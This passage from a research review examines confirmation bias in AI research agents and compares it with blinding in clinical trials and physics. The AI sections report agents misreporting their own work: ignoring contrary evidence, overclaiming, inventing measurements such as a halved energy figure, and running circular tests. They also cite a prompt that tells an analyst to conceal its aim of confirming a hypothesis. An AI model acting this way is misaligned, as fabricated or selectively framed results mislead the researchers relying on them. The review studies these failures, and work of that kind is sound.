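| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

None of the changes for the last three models was statistically detectable. Xiao and Yu also ran Claude Fable 5 but excluded it from this comparison because its non-response rate was higher in one condition than in the other.

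The two GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers mainly because of what they searched for. The suggested name appeared in 79 per cent of Luna's queries, up from 14 per cent without the suggestion, and in 68 per cent of Sol's, up from 15. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so these queries mostly returned documents about the wrong author. Sol often didn't find the contrary evidence, but in the 66 trials where it opened a document supporting the correct author, it never gave the wrong name.

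Opus 5 also searched for the suggested name more often, in 29 per cent of queries against 16, but it still found and opened the contrary documents. This shows at which step the models diverged, but not why their search habits differ. Recency alone can't explain the difference, since the GPT-5.6 models are recent too. The keyword tool may also exaggerate the problem. Xiao and Yu note that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from a habit of copying the user's words into the search box.

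GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened the contrary documents about as often with the suggestion as without it, but with it they were more likely to give the wrong answer afterwards. When GLM-5 opened such a document, it gave the wrong name in 25 per cent of trials with the suggestion and 1 per cent without it. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 18 and 5 per cent. A separate summarizer could reduce such failures in reading the evidence. Qwen3-Next mostly failed because it did not open the contrary documents that appeared in its results.

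When Xiao and Yu added an instruction to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened contrary documents hardly more often, so the instruction seems to have changed how it weighed them. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Sonnet 4.6, which had no detectable bias, barely changed. For Sol, the instruction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without a second model instance.

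### Analysing data to support a hypothesis

Data analysis gives an agent more choices than a keyword search does. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate. The analysts wrote and ran their own code, then reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. There were three hypotheses:

- football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin;
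- AI assistance makes programmers slower;
- people who watch more national television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely.

The researchers ran four models with five versions of the prompt, which they call personas. The sceptical persona suspects that the hypothesis is false and expects to disconfirm it. The second is neutral, and the third is already convinced that the hypothesis is true but must follow sound practice. The last two are told to search for the analysis that most strongly supports the hypothesis.

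On the same data, the share of analyses reporting support differed by 34 percentage points between the sceptical persona and the strongest confirmation-seeking one for the television hypothesis, and by 66 for the programming hypothesis. These differences remained after an AI auditor had rejected many analyses as invalid. The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, rejecting 21 to 23 per cent of those with the first three personas and 53 to 57 per cent of those with the two confirmation-seeking ones.

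The remaining analyses differed in choices that a reviewer might accept. With the programming data, the strongest confirmation-seeking persona removed outliers much more often. With the television data, it tended to ignore the survey weights, which correct for how respondents were chosen. With the football data, the sceptical persona often allowed for repeated observations of the same player, which increases the uncertainty, while the confirmation-seeking persona used less cautious methods.

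Bertran and colleagues' confirmation-seeking prompts told the analyst models to present the most supportive defensible analysis as the main result, so the experiment measured both which analysis the models chose and what they chose to report. All four models date from 2025, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models are as easy to steer.

The analysts also showed a bias that no persona had introduced. In pilot runs on the football data, they often stated the conclusion of the well-known original study before looking at the data.

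### Are the models defending a belief or following a hint?

The strongest confirmation-seeking prompt states that maximizing the evidence for the hypothesis "is your primary objective and goal", and instructs the analyst not to mention this in the report. Because an analyst that complies is following instructions, the 66-point difference shows how far instructions can shift an analysis, but it is little evidence of how an agent treats a hypothesis it is free to reject.

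The persona that only starts out convinced is closer to ordinary confirmation bias, and its effect seems to have been smaller. For the football and programming data, the two personas told to find support produced lower p-values (stronger statistical evidence) than the other three.

The search experiment has a similar weakness. Its wrong answer came from a user, and Xiao and Yu accept that the agents may have trusted or tried to please that user. Research agents usually write their own hypotheses, so if models favour a hypothesis only when a user endorses it, a separate summarizer has much less bias to correct.

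Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was detectable. This suggests that the user's endorsement contributed a lot to the earlier effect. But the people and events were fictional, so the agents had no grounds for a confident guess and little reason to favour the one they made.

But obedience does not explain everything. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a note asserting a fault changed an AI judge's findings far more than a note telling the judge to check for one. In the number game, the models tested their own guesses, which no user had endorsed.

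*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) also measured how models treat their own earlier answers. Its task uses general rules that allow exceptions, with invented words so that the model can't rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule that Kitylus normally glow supports the conclusion that a particular Kitylu glows, unless a later fact shows that this one is an exception. After each new fact, the model is asked whether the conclusion holds. For cases in which the model had just answered "yes", the study compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact overturned it.

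On rules of this type, GPT-5.1 was 93.5 percentage points less accurate when the new fact defeated the conclusion, and it correctly changed its answer in only 3.5 per cent of those cases. The gap was 67 points for Qwen3-32B when it did not write out its reasoning and less than 1 point when it did. GPT-5 mini recognized in 95 per cent of cases that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20 per cent. A separate summarizer would not prevent this error, because the model had already interpreted the fact correctly.

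These gaps, too, can reflect more than confirmation bias. A model that tends to answer "yes" would score well on supporting facts and badly on defeating ones, whether or not its earlier answer influenced it. The question format also affects the gaps. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions they asked after each fact, the gap for one Gemma 4 model rose from about zero to 26 points. Giving the same facts to a fresh instance without the earlier answers would provide a better comparison, because its errors could not come from defending those answers.

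Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unproductive search steps. Eight of nine models were then less likely to change strategy than after an equally long record of neutral searches. To test whether it matters who did the earlier work, they presented the same unproductive steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference for any model. Agents can therefore keep using a poor strategy because of what is in their context, even when they have no reason to treat it as their own work.

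## What do hypothesis-confirming errors look like in AI-run research?

When agents carry out whole research projects, four kinds of error can protect a favoured conclusion. Agents can misread results, report them selectively, invent them, or run experiments that had little chance of contradicting the hypothesis. A blind summary of the results could catch some misreadings and some invented numbers. It would miss most selective reporting and nearly all faulty experiments, because the results it describes don't show those errors.

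The evidence comes from researchers who examined agents' logs, code and data files as well as their finished reports. Unlike the controlled tasks with known answers, these projects rarely let researchers clearly distinguish bias from carelessness.

### How often the errors occur

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the broadest survey of failures, tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science in seven fields, for a total of 800 runs. In 70 of the tasks, the agent received an account of what the field believed and an open question. The other 30 had a measurable target, such as a published best score. The agent had to plan the work, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it.

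Experts first read complete runs without a checklist and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then judged all 800 runs. On 50 runs that people also labelled, people agreed with 85 per cent of the patterns the agent reported, and the agent found 81 per cent of the patterns people had found.

One of the 45 patterns is confirmation bias, which the researchers define as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counterevidence. The judge found a clear case in 258 runs (32 per cent) and a qualified case in another 162. The rate of clear cases ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 42 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall but still showed confirmation bias in 37 per cent of its runs.

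Confirmation bias is one of the patterns that can protect a hypothesis. The table sorts nine of them by type of error, and one run can show several.

| Type of error | Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misread results | Conclusion does not follow from the results | 77.5% |
| | Bug or noise presented as a discovery | 52.4% |
| | Confirmation bias | 32.2% |
| Selective reporting | Overclaiming or hiding negative results | 78.1% |
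| | Contrary evidence noted, then ignored in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Invented results | Made-up measurements, tables or charts | 15.6% |
| Faulty experiments | Circular test or reliance on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| | Experiment does not test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
| | Hypothesis that no result could refute | 44.6% |

These percentages are rough and may be too high. The researchers instructed the judge to describe 25 to 40 separate problems per run, and a checking program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. A judge with a quota is likely to include marginal cases. The researchers also don't report how well the judge agreed with people on each pattern, so the error in the 32 per cent figure is unknown.

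Most of the patterns also don't show whether the errors favour the agent's hypothesis. A careless agent would sometimes err against its own hypothesis, while a biased one would mostly err in its favour. The best evidence comes from the agents' reviews of their own reports. Agents missed a critical flaw in 502 runs but invented one in only 3. Part of that gap may arise because a judge looking for flaws notices missed ones more easily than invented ones, but the gap is very large.

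### An agent that defended a negative result

In the paper's worked example of confirmation bias, an agent dismissed a sound objection to its own negative result. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, was using data it had generated itself to test how accurately models could detect slipping. No model exceeded 85 per cent accuracy, and the agent declared its hypothesis refuted.

In its discussion, the agent called it "plausible" that the artificial data was harder than real data, but gave three reasons for setting the objection aside, none of which showed that the data was realistically difficult. The first was a pattern that followed automatically from how the agent had built the data. The second was a perfect score in a condition without touch, which was irrelevant to the objection. The third was an unfair comparison between two different kinds of model.

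The agent also had direct evidence that the difficulty affected accuracy, which had reached 100 per cent in an earlier version of its data where the slips were several times larger. The judge concluded that the agent had engineered the negative result. The log supports a weaker claim, that the result depended on a setting the agent had chosen, whatever its reason.

A check that looks only for exaggerated successes would miss a case like this. A blind summary of the final experiment would not have helped, since it would have correctly reported that no model exceeded 85 per cent. A summary of both versions would have shown the 100 per cent score alongside the later one, but only if the agent or its software had given the summarizer both sets of results.

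### Misread results

A blind summary is most useful when the agent's description of a result is wrong. In another DeepSeek V4 Pro run, the agent rebuilt a published method for estimating the time on a person's body clock and tested it on artificial data. The program gave almost the same answer, about 11.5 hours, for every input. It was within two hours of the correct time in 16.7 per cent of cases, the rate expected by chance. This is a typical sign of a broken program, but the agent presented it as a discovery about which features of real biological data the method exploits. A summarizer that saw only the predictions would probably have started by reporting that they were nearly identical.

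Agents can also fail to use a result at all. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), using more than 25,000 runs across eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks were routine procedures, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others, such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

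Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of about 620 runs by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and linked the steps that depended on one another. A result counted as ignored if it had no link to a later step. Three experts checked 25 of these runs and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels and links.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
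|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored at least one result | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Sonnet 4.5 ignored results most often but also revised its hypotheses most often. It tended to call more tools per run, which gave it more opportunities to do both.

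Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* presents the 26 per cent as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. But it is a share of all the analysed runs, including any in which no contradictory evidence appeared. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise, so the success rate among agents that did meet contradictory evidence could be higher.

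Much of the ignored evidence probably has little to do with confirmation bias. Agents ignored results in 82 per cent of runs on routine procedures and in 60 per cent of runs that required hypotheses, the opposite of what we would expect if they were mainly protecting their hypotheses. The agent software may also have contributed, because it cut earlier tool results to 100 characters when the conversation grew too long. Patterns closer to confirmation bias were rarer. Depending on the model, agents committed to a hypothesis on one-sided evidence in 6 to 13 per cent of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 8 to 24 per cent.

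One of those contradictions shows the limits of a better description, because the agent had already worked out what a separate summarizer would have told it. Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulation of that molecule predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations can contain errors.

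Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better agent software alone cannot fix these failures. In their statistical analysis, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of agent software accounted for 1.5 per cent. However, they compared only two simple designs, and both kept the whole history in one conversation. Neither used a separate model instance to read the results, so the finding is weak evidence against using one as a summarizer. The models they tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

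An agent might change its mind without recording it, which would make these counts too harsh. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper's protocol makes the agent attach every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, so a reader can check whether the evidence justified the change, which is not possible with a log of tests alone.

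### Selective reporting

Agents often identify a problem but leave it out of their main conclusion. In one run in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. But the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8 per cent of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60 per cent was typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 per cent figure.

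In 660 of the 800 runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a severe flaw in its work and failed to fix it. This was the most common of the 45 patterns. The instructions may explain part of that rate. The printed prompt instructed agents to reread the finished report as a sceptical reviewer and add a section naming its weakest point. It also instructed them to hedge the conclusion honestly if the evidence was weak, but it did not tell them to revise the report after the review. Many agents may have treated the review as one more section to write.

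Other reports present accurate numbers in a flattering way. One agent trained two image detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither was usable, but the agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement. A blind summary would probably have included both scores and might have noted that they were very low. The agent could still have written the same headline, and readers could have noticed the omission only by seeing the summary.

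A separate reader can also become biased by the material it receives. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of AI agents. Claude models wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated the output. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted by a conference for AI-written research.

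The agents repeatedly described failed experiments as successes. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95 per cent below published results. Trehan and Chopra traced the false successes to evaluations that relied on report files from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs. The evaluator was a separate instance of a different model, but the reports it read already contained the favourable interpretation.

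The researchers recommend evaluating raw logs, statistics and original outputs. For a separate summarizer, this means the software should pass it the data directly and leave out the agent's notes. The advice is based on an informal assessment of four projects, which does not show how much difference raw data would make.

Selection can also happen before anyone writes a report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers. They invented a task in which a program had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training.

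Both systems use an internal score to choose which experiments to report, and that score includes results on the test data. Luo and colleagues found that the score favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. The test data therefore no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the method works.

The size of this effect depends on how many experiments the system can choose from. Suppose it tests 20 methods on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and none is better than guessing. Their scores will vary by chance around 50 per cent, and the best will typically be about 53 per cent. If the system reports only that method, a blind summary will describe its score correctly, but readers can't tell that the score could easily be due to chance unless they know about the other 19.

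Luo and colleagues found only some of the kinds of favouritism they looked for. Neither system used test data in training, and they found no evidence that either reported only the measures that made its method look good. The systems tended to choose datasets that had strong published results or were near the top of the list, and did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well. Both sometimes created their own data, or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in their papers.

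### Invented results

Agents invent results much less often than they misread or overstate real ones, but the rate of invention varies widely between models. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

In one run, an agent using MiniMax M3 was combining published studies of weight gain but could not read the tables in one source because they were images. The agent assumed a typical weight for the control group, used that and the text to estimate the missing averages, and included them in its analysis. It labelled this step a reconstruction, but then reported effect sizes and confidence intervals as if they were based on measurements. A summarizer that received the finished table could not have detected that some of the numbers were guesses.

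A blind summary could expose an invented number if the real one is still in the files. An agent using GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections from a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules for both the reduced network and the full one, and the agent had halved that figure. A summarizer that read the file would have reported no change in energy use, but someone would still have had to compare the summary with the report.

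Outright invention also accounts for few of the failures in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark by Kim and colleagues in which 114 of 135 submissions failed a research integrity check. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the benchmark used nine agents, and every agent wrote one follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times. The integrity check covered, for example, whether the reported values matched recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code.

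A submission failed if it missed any integrity criterion that counted. Claude Opus 4.8 met about 65 per cent of these criteria, but none of its submissions met them all. The judge found hard-coded results presented as computed in only 2 of the 135 submissions, and misreported results for comparison methods in 15. Fully sound submissions were rare, but the failure rate does not show that most submissions contained made-up data.

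Six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on all 15 tasks, while the best agent failed it on 4. No submission passed all three checks, which covered integrity, completeness, and the standard a scientist in the field would expect.

### Faulty experiments

Errors in experimental design are the hardest to catch with a blind summary. The results can be real and accurately described, even though the outcome would have looked much the same if the hypothesis were false.

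One agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* set out to show that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It said it would abandon the hypothesis only if more than half of the papers it collected already combined all three and formed a mature discipline. By its own count, about 0.67 per cent of them did. The threshold was so high that the count could not realistically have refuted the hypothesis.

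Another agent tried to explain why four compounds break down at different temperatures. It adjusted the parameters of its model until the model reproduced the known temperatures, then reported a match to within about 0.1 degrees as evidence for its proposed mechanism. The match was guaranteed because the agent had fitted the model to those temperatures. An automated scorer that compared the agent's conclusion with the published one still gave it 0.9 out of 1.

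A third agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network and found average errors of about 6 per cent for the simple model and 49 per cent for the network. It concluded that neural networks were unnecessary for the task. But it had given recent values of the quantity being forecast to the simple model and not to the neural network. The agent's own analysis showed that the value from an hour earlier was the most useful input. A summary that gave only the average errors would have made the comparison look decisive.

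Someone who can read the code has a better chance of finding such problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect flaws in AI-run projects. It was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when also given the logs and code.

But the extra material makes blinding harder. An agent usually states its hypothesis in its log, and its code often shows what it expected to find. A reader also can't judge whether an experiment was a fair test without knowing what it was supposed to test. Catching a faulty experiment therefore requires much of the information that a separate summarizer is designed not to have.

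## What does blinding achieve in human science?

Blinding can greatly reduce bias when a judgement leaves room for interpretation and the person making it expects or wants a particular answer. Its average effect is less certain, because the two main ways of measuring it in clinical trials give different results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people it might influence. The guideline traces the method to Benjamin Franklin, who showed that mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it.

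Scientists use blinding at several stages of a study. In blind assessment, the person who scores the outcomes does not know which treatment each patient received. In blind analysis, the analyst works on altered data until every analysis choice is final. In blind interpretation, researchers write their conclusions before they know which group is which. Blind interpretation is the closest human counterpart to having a separate model instance summarize results.

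### Blind assessment

Expectations can change what people record even when they have little at stake. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, recount an early experiment in which students tested rats in a maze. Students who believed their rats had been bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed the opposite, although all the rats were ordinary and assigned at random. The students may have scored the rats differently, handled them differently, or both.

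Trials can isolate the effect of blinding on scoring by having two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who does not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, both assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

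The researchers first calculated an odds ratio for each assessor, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds of failure without it. They then compared the two:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessor / odds ratio from blinded assessor

A value below 1 means that the treatment looked better to the assessor who knew who had received it. The average was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 per cent on average.

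A few misjudged patients can produce such a bias. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, for example, the unblinded assessor might count six treated patients as successes whom the blinded assessor counts as failures.

| Assessor | Failures among treated patients | Failures among controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 | (20/80) / (25/75) = 0.75 |
| Unblinded | 14 of 100 | 25 of 100 | (14/86) / (25/75) = 0.49 |

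The ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.65, although the assessors disagree about only 3 per cent of the patients. In the real trials, correcting a median of 3 per cent of the assessments would also have removed the difference. The assessors in those trials disagreed much more often, with a median agreement of 78 per cent, but many of the disagreements cancelled out. How often two assessors agree is therefore a poor test for bias. An AI agent and a separate summarizer could agree about nearly every result, and the agent's reading could still favour its hypothesis each time they differed.

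The unblinded assessors were too generous to both groups, but more so to the treated patients. In the treatment groups they recorded 35 per cent fewer failures than the blinded assessors did, and in the control groups 18 per cent fewer.

The size of the bias varied greatly between trials, and in 6 of the 21 the unblinded assessor's result was no more favourable to the treatment than the blinded assessor's. In one trial, which compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug, the assessors probably favoured the older intravenous version. Counting that trial as biased in the opposite direction would raise the average exaggeration from 36 to 43 per cent. Because assessors' preferences differ so much, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average to correct the results of other trials.

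The same group extended the comparison to outcomes scored on a scale, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), and to the time until an event, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) gives both results. On scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). For the time until an event, the ratio of hazard ratios, which works like the ratio of odds ratios, was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

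Holman and colleagues looked for the same problem outside medicine. They matched blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar experiments that were not blind, and extracted the results without knowing which experiments were blind. In 53 of 83 usable pairs, the experiment without blinding found the larger effect. On average, effects were about 27 per cent larger without blinding, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, though the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.55. Blinding was also rare. For 73 of the 93 blind experiments they started with, the first comparable paper they found was not blind.

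These pairs came from different laboratories, so something other than blinding may explain part of the gap. In a wider search of thousands of life science papers, those that did not use blinding had a higher share of statistically significant findings than those that did, but the exact p-values of the two groups did not differ detectably.

In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a study of nerve connections in the disease ALS, one assessor made the same measurements with and without blinding. The two sets of measurements did not differ dramatically, but the groups being compared differed significantly only when the assessor knew which group was which.

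### Why the largest comparison found no average effect

The MetaBLIND study found no clear average effect of blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) collected 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials on one medical question, for a total of 1,153 trials. They compared blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences across meta-analyses. As before, a ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials showed more benefit.

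| People blinded or not | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 | 0.61–1.34 |
| Patients | Judged by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 | 0.69–1.39 |
| Healthcare providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 | 0.84–1.19 |
| Healthcare providers | Judged by blinded patients or observers | 13 (91) | 0.97 | 0.64–1.45 |
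| Outcome assessors | Subjective judgements | 46 (397) | 1.01 | 0.86–1.18 |

The result for assessors is the most relevant to a separate summarizer and the hardest to reconcile with the earlier reviews. It was also no stronger for more subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.94 for the least subjective and 1.10 for the most, though the intervals around both were wide.

The main difference is that Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials. Almost nothing but the assessor's knowledge could differ between the two judgements, but separate trials can also differ in their patients, treatments and how carefully the researchers ran them. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that most such differences should make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, because unblinded trials tend to have other flaws. But some could hide a real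 effect of not blinding. For instance, trials that imitate everyday care may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits, because patients follow the treatment less strictly.

Errors in sorting the trials would also pull the ratio towards 1. Publications often describe blinding poorly, and an assessor who starts out blind may work out who received which treatment during the trial.

The two methods also cover different kinds of trial. Fifteen of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, while 25 of the 46 meta-analyses in MetaBLIND's comparison of assessors concerned drugs. Few researchers pay for two sets of assessors, and those who do may expect bias to be a problem.

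The average could also be near 1 if assessors favour the new treatment in some trials, favour the old one in others, and have no preference in many. The results of unblinded trials should then vary more than those of blinded trials, but MetaBLIND's estimate of that variation was too imprecise to show whether they do.

The disagreement may also be smaller than the averages suggest. The interval for yes-or-no outcomes in the 2012 review runs from 0.43 to 0.96, and MetaBLIND's interval for assessors runs from 0.86 to 1.18. An average exaggeration of about 10 per cent would fit both.

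*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, finds moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within trials that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, and low-certainty evidence of the same tendency from comparisons between trials. The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias a judgement, but they are a poor guide to how much bias to expect in a trial chosen at random.

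### Blind analysis and the hidden offset

Physicists often measure a single number that theory has already predicted. An analyst who gets an unexpected value may look for mistakes until the value seems reasonable and then stop. Each correction can be valid, but the decision to stop depends on the value. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the value until the analysis is finished.

Muon g-2, an experiment at Fermilab, is a good example. A muon is a short-lived particle similar to an electron but heavier, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field, the direction of this magnet rotates relative to the muon's motion, at a frequency that depends on all the particles that can interact with the muon, including any that physicists have not yet discovered. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value about 2.4 parts per million (ppm) away from the theoretical prediction, a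 possible sign of new particles. The analysts at Fermilab therefore knew which results would be exciting and which would be disappointing.

The first layer of blinding was in the equipment. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the clock that timed the detectors ran at a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, instead of its nominal 40 MHz. If the clock ran at 39.998 MHz and the analysts assumed 40, every frequency would look 50 ppm too high, so a true frequency of 229,100 rotations per second would appear as about 229,111.

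Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the clock's real setting, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). The physicists also kept the clock out of their own reach. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that it was in a covered, locked crate, which Fermilab scientists from outside the experiment checked every week.

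The second layer was in the software. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how each analysis group chose a phrase, which a program converted into a hidden offset. The program drew the offset from a range of about 24 ppm in either direction, ten times the disputed discrepancy. The group saw only

value shown = measured value + hidden offset

Suppose two teams measure how far the frequency lies from a reference value, in ppm. The measured values below still include the unknown error from the clock.

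| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value (hidden) | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| Team's own offset (hidden) | +7.3 | −11.6 |
| Value the team sees | 37.3 | 18.5 |
| Value with a common offset of +4.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 |

Team A can still measure how much a correction changes its result. If it corrects for cases in which two particles hit a detector together and look like one, its displayed value might move from 37.3 to 37.7. The team then knows that the correction shifts its result by 0.4, because a constant offset does not affect differences. But it can't tell whether the shift brings the result closer to the theory or further away. It also can't adjust its analysis to match Team B's result, because the two displayed values have different offsets.

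When both teams have finished, they switch to the common offset and find that they differ by only 0.1 ppm. They still do not know the answer, because they remove the common offset and learn the clock's real frequency only after they agree to publish. If the clock had added 50 ppm, Team A's final value would be 30.0 − 50 = −20.0 ppm.

Five teams at Fermilab followed this procedure for the final data, using four ways of reconstructing the detector signals and ten ways of fitting the data. Independent reviewers examined the analyses before the teams moved to a common offset. The final result, combined with the experiment's earlier data, has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. No one analysed the same data without blinding, so the experiment does not show how much bias the procedure prevented. Comparing the teams' results also could not have revealed an error that all five shared.

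The Brookhaven experiment had used a similar method. The final value depends on two frequencies, one for the muon and one for the magnetic field. *Muon g-2*, a review of theory and experiment, explains that separate groups analysed the two frequencies with separate hidden offsets, so neither group could calculate the final value alone.

### Analysis blinding against preregistration

A hidden offset suits a single number, but blind analysis can also use altered datasets. In a study of whether religious people report greater well-being, for example, a program can shuffle the religiosity scores among the participants. The analysts can still find missing answers, extreme values and faulty questions, and write code to handle them. Any relation between religiosity and well-being in the shuffled data is accidental, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they want. When they are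 satisfied with the code, they run it unchanged on the real data.

Psychologists more often use preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in writing before seeing the results. Its weakness is that real data often contain surprises. For example, a plan might call for a method that assumes evenly spread data, but the answers might bunch at the top of the scale. Researchers then have to follow an unsuitable plan or depart from it, and departing from it makes the study exploratory.

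*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers, 2023) reports on 120 teams that answered the same questions about religiosity and well-being from the same dataset. Some teams preregistered their analysis, and the others developed it blind, on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and in fewer respects when they did. The researchers had also expected blinding to save time, but the two methods took about equally long.

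This experiment measured how closely teams kept to their plans, not how accurate their conclusions were. No one knows the true relation between religiosity and well-being, so the researchers could not score the teams' conclusions as right or wrong.

The project also shows that neither method stops a conclusion from depending on which reasonable analysis a team chooses. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues report that all but 3 teams found a positive relation between religiosity and well-being. On the second question, whether the relation depends on how normal it is to be religious in a country, only 65 per cent found a clear positive effect. Each team had settled its analysis before seeing the real results, but the teams had chosen different survey items and different variables to control for.

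### Blind interpretation

Two honest researchers can agree on every number in a table and still disagree about what the numbers mean. Suppose pain falls by 10 points more on a 100-point scale in group A than in group B. A surgeon who believes in an operation may call the difference a promising benefit if group A had the real operation, but too small to matter if group A had the sham operation. Under blind interpretation, the surgeon decides what the difference means before learning which group had the real operation.

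Järvinen, Sihvonen and colleagues (2014), in *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias*, describe the procedure. It works as follows:

1. A statistician gives the trial's writing committee the results, with the groups labelled A and B.
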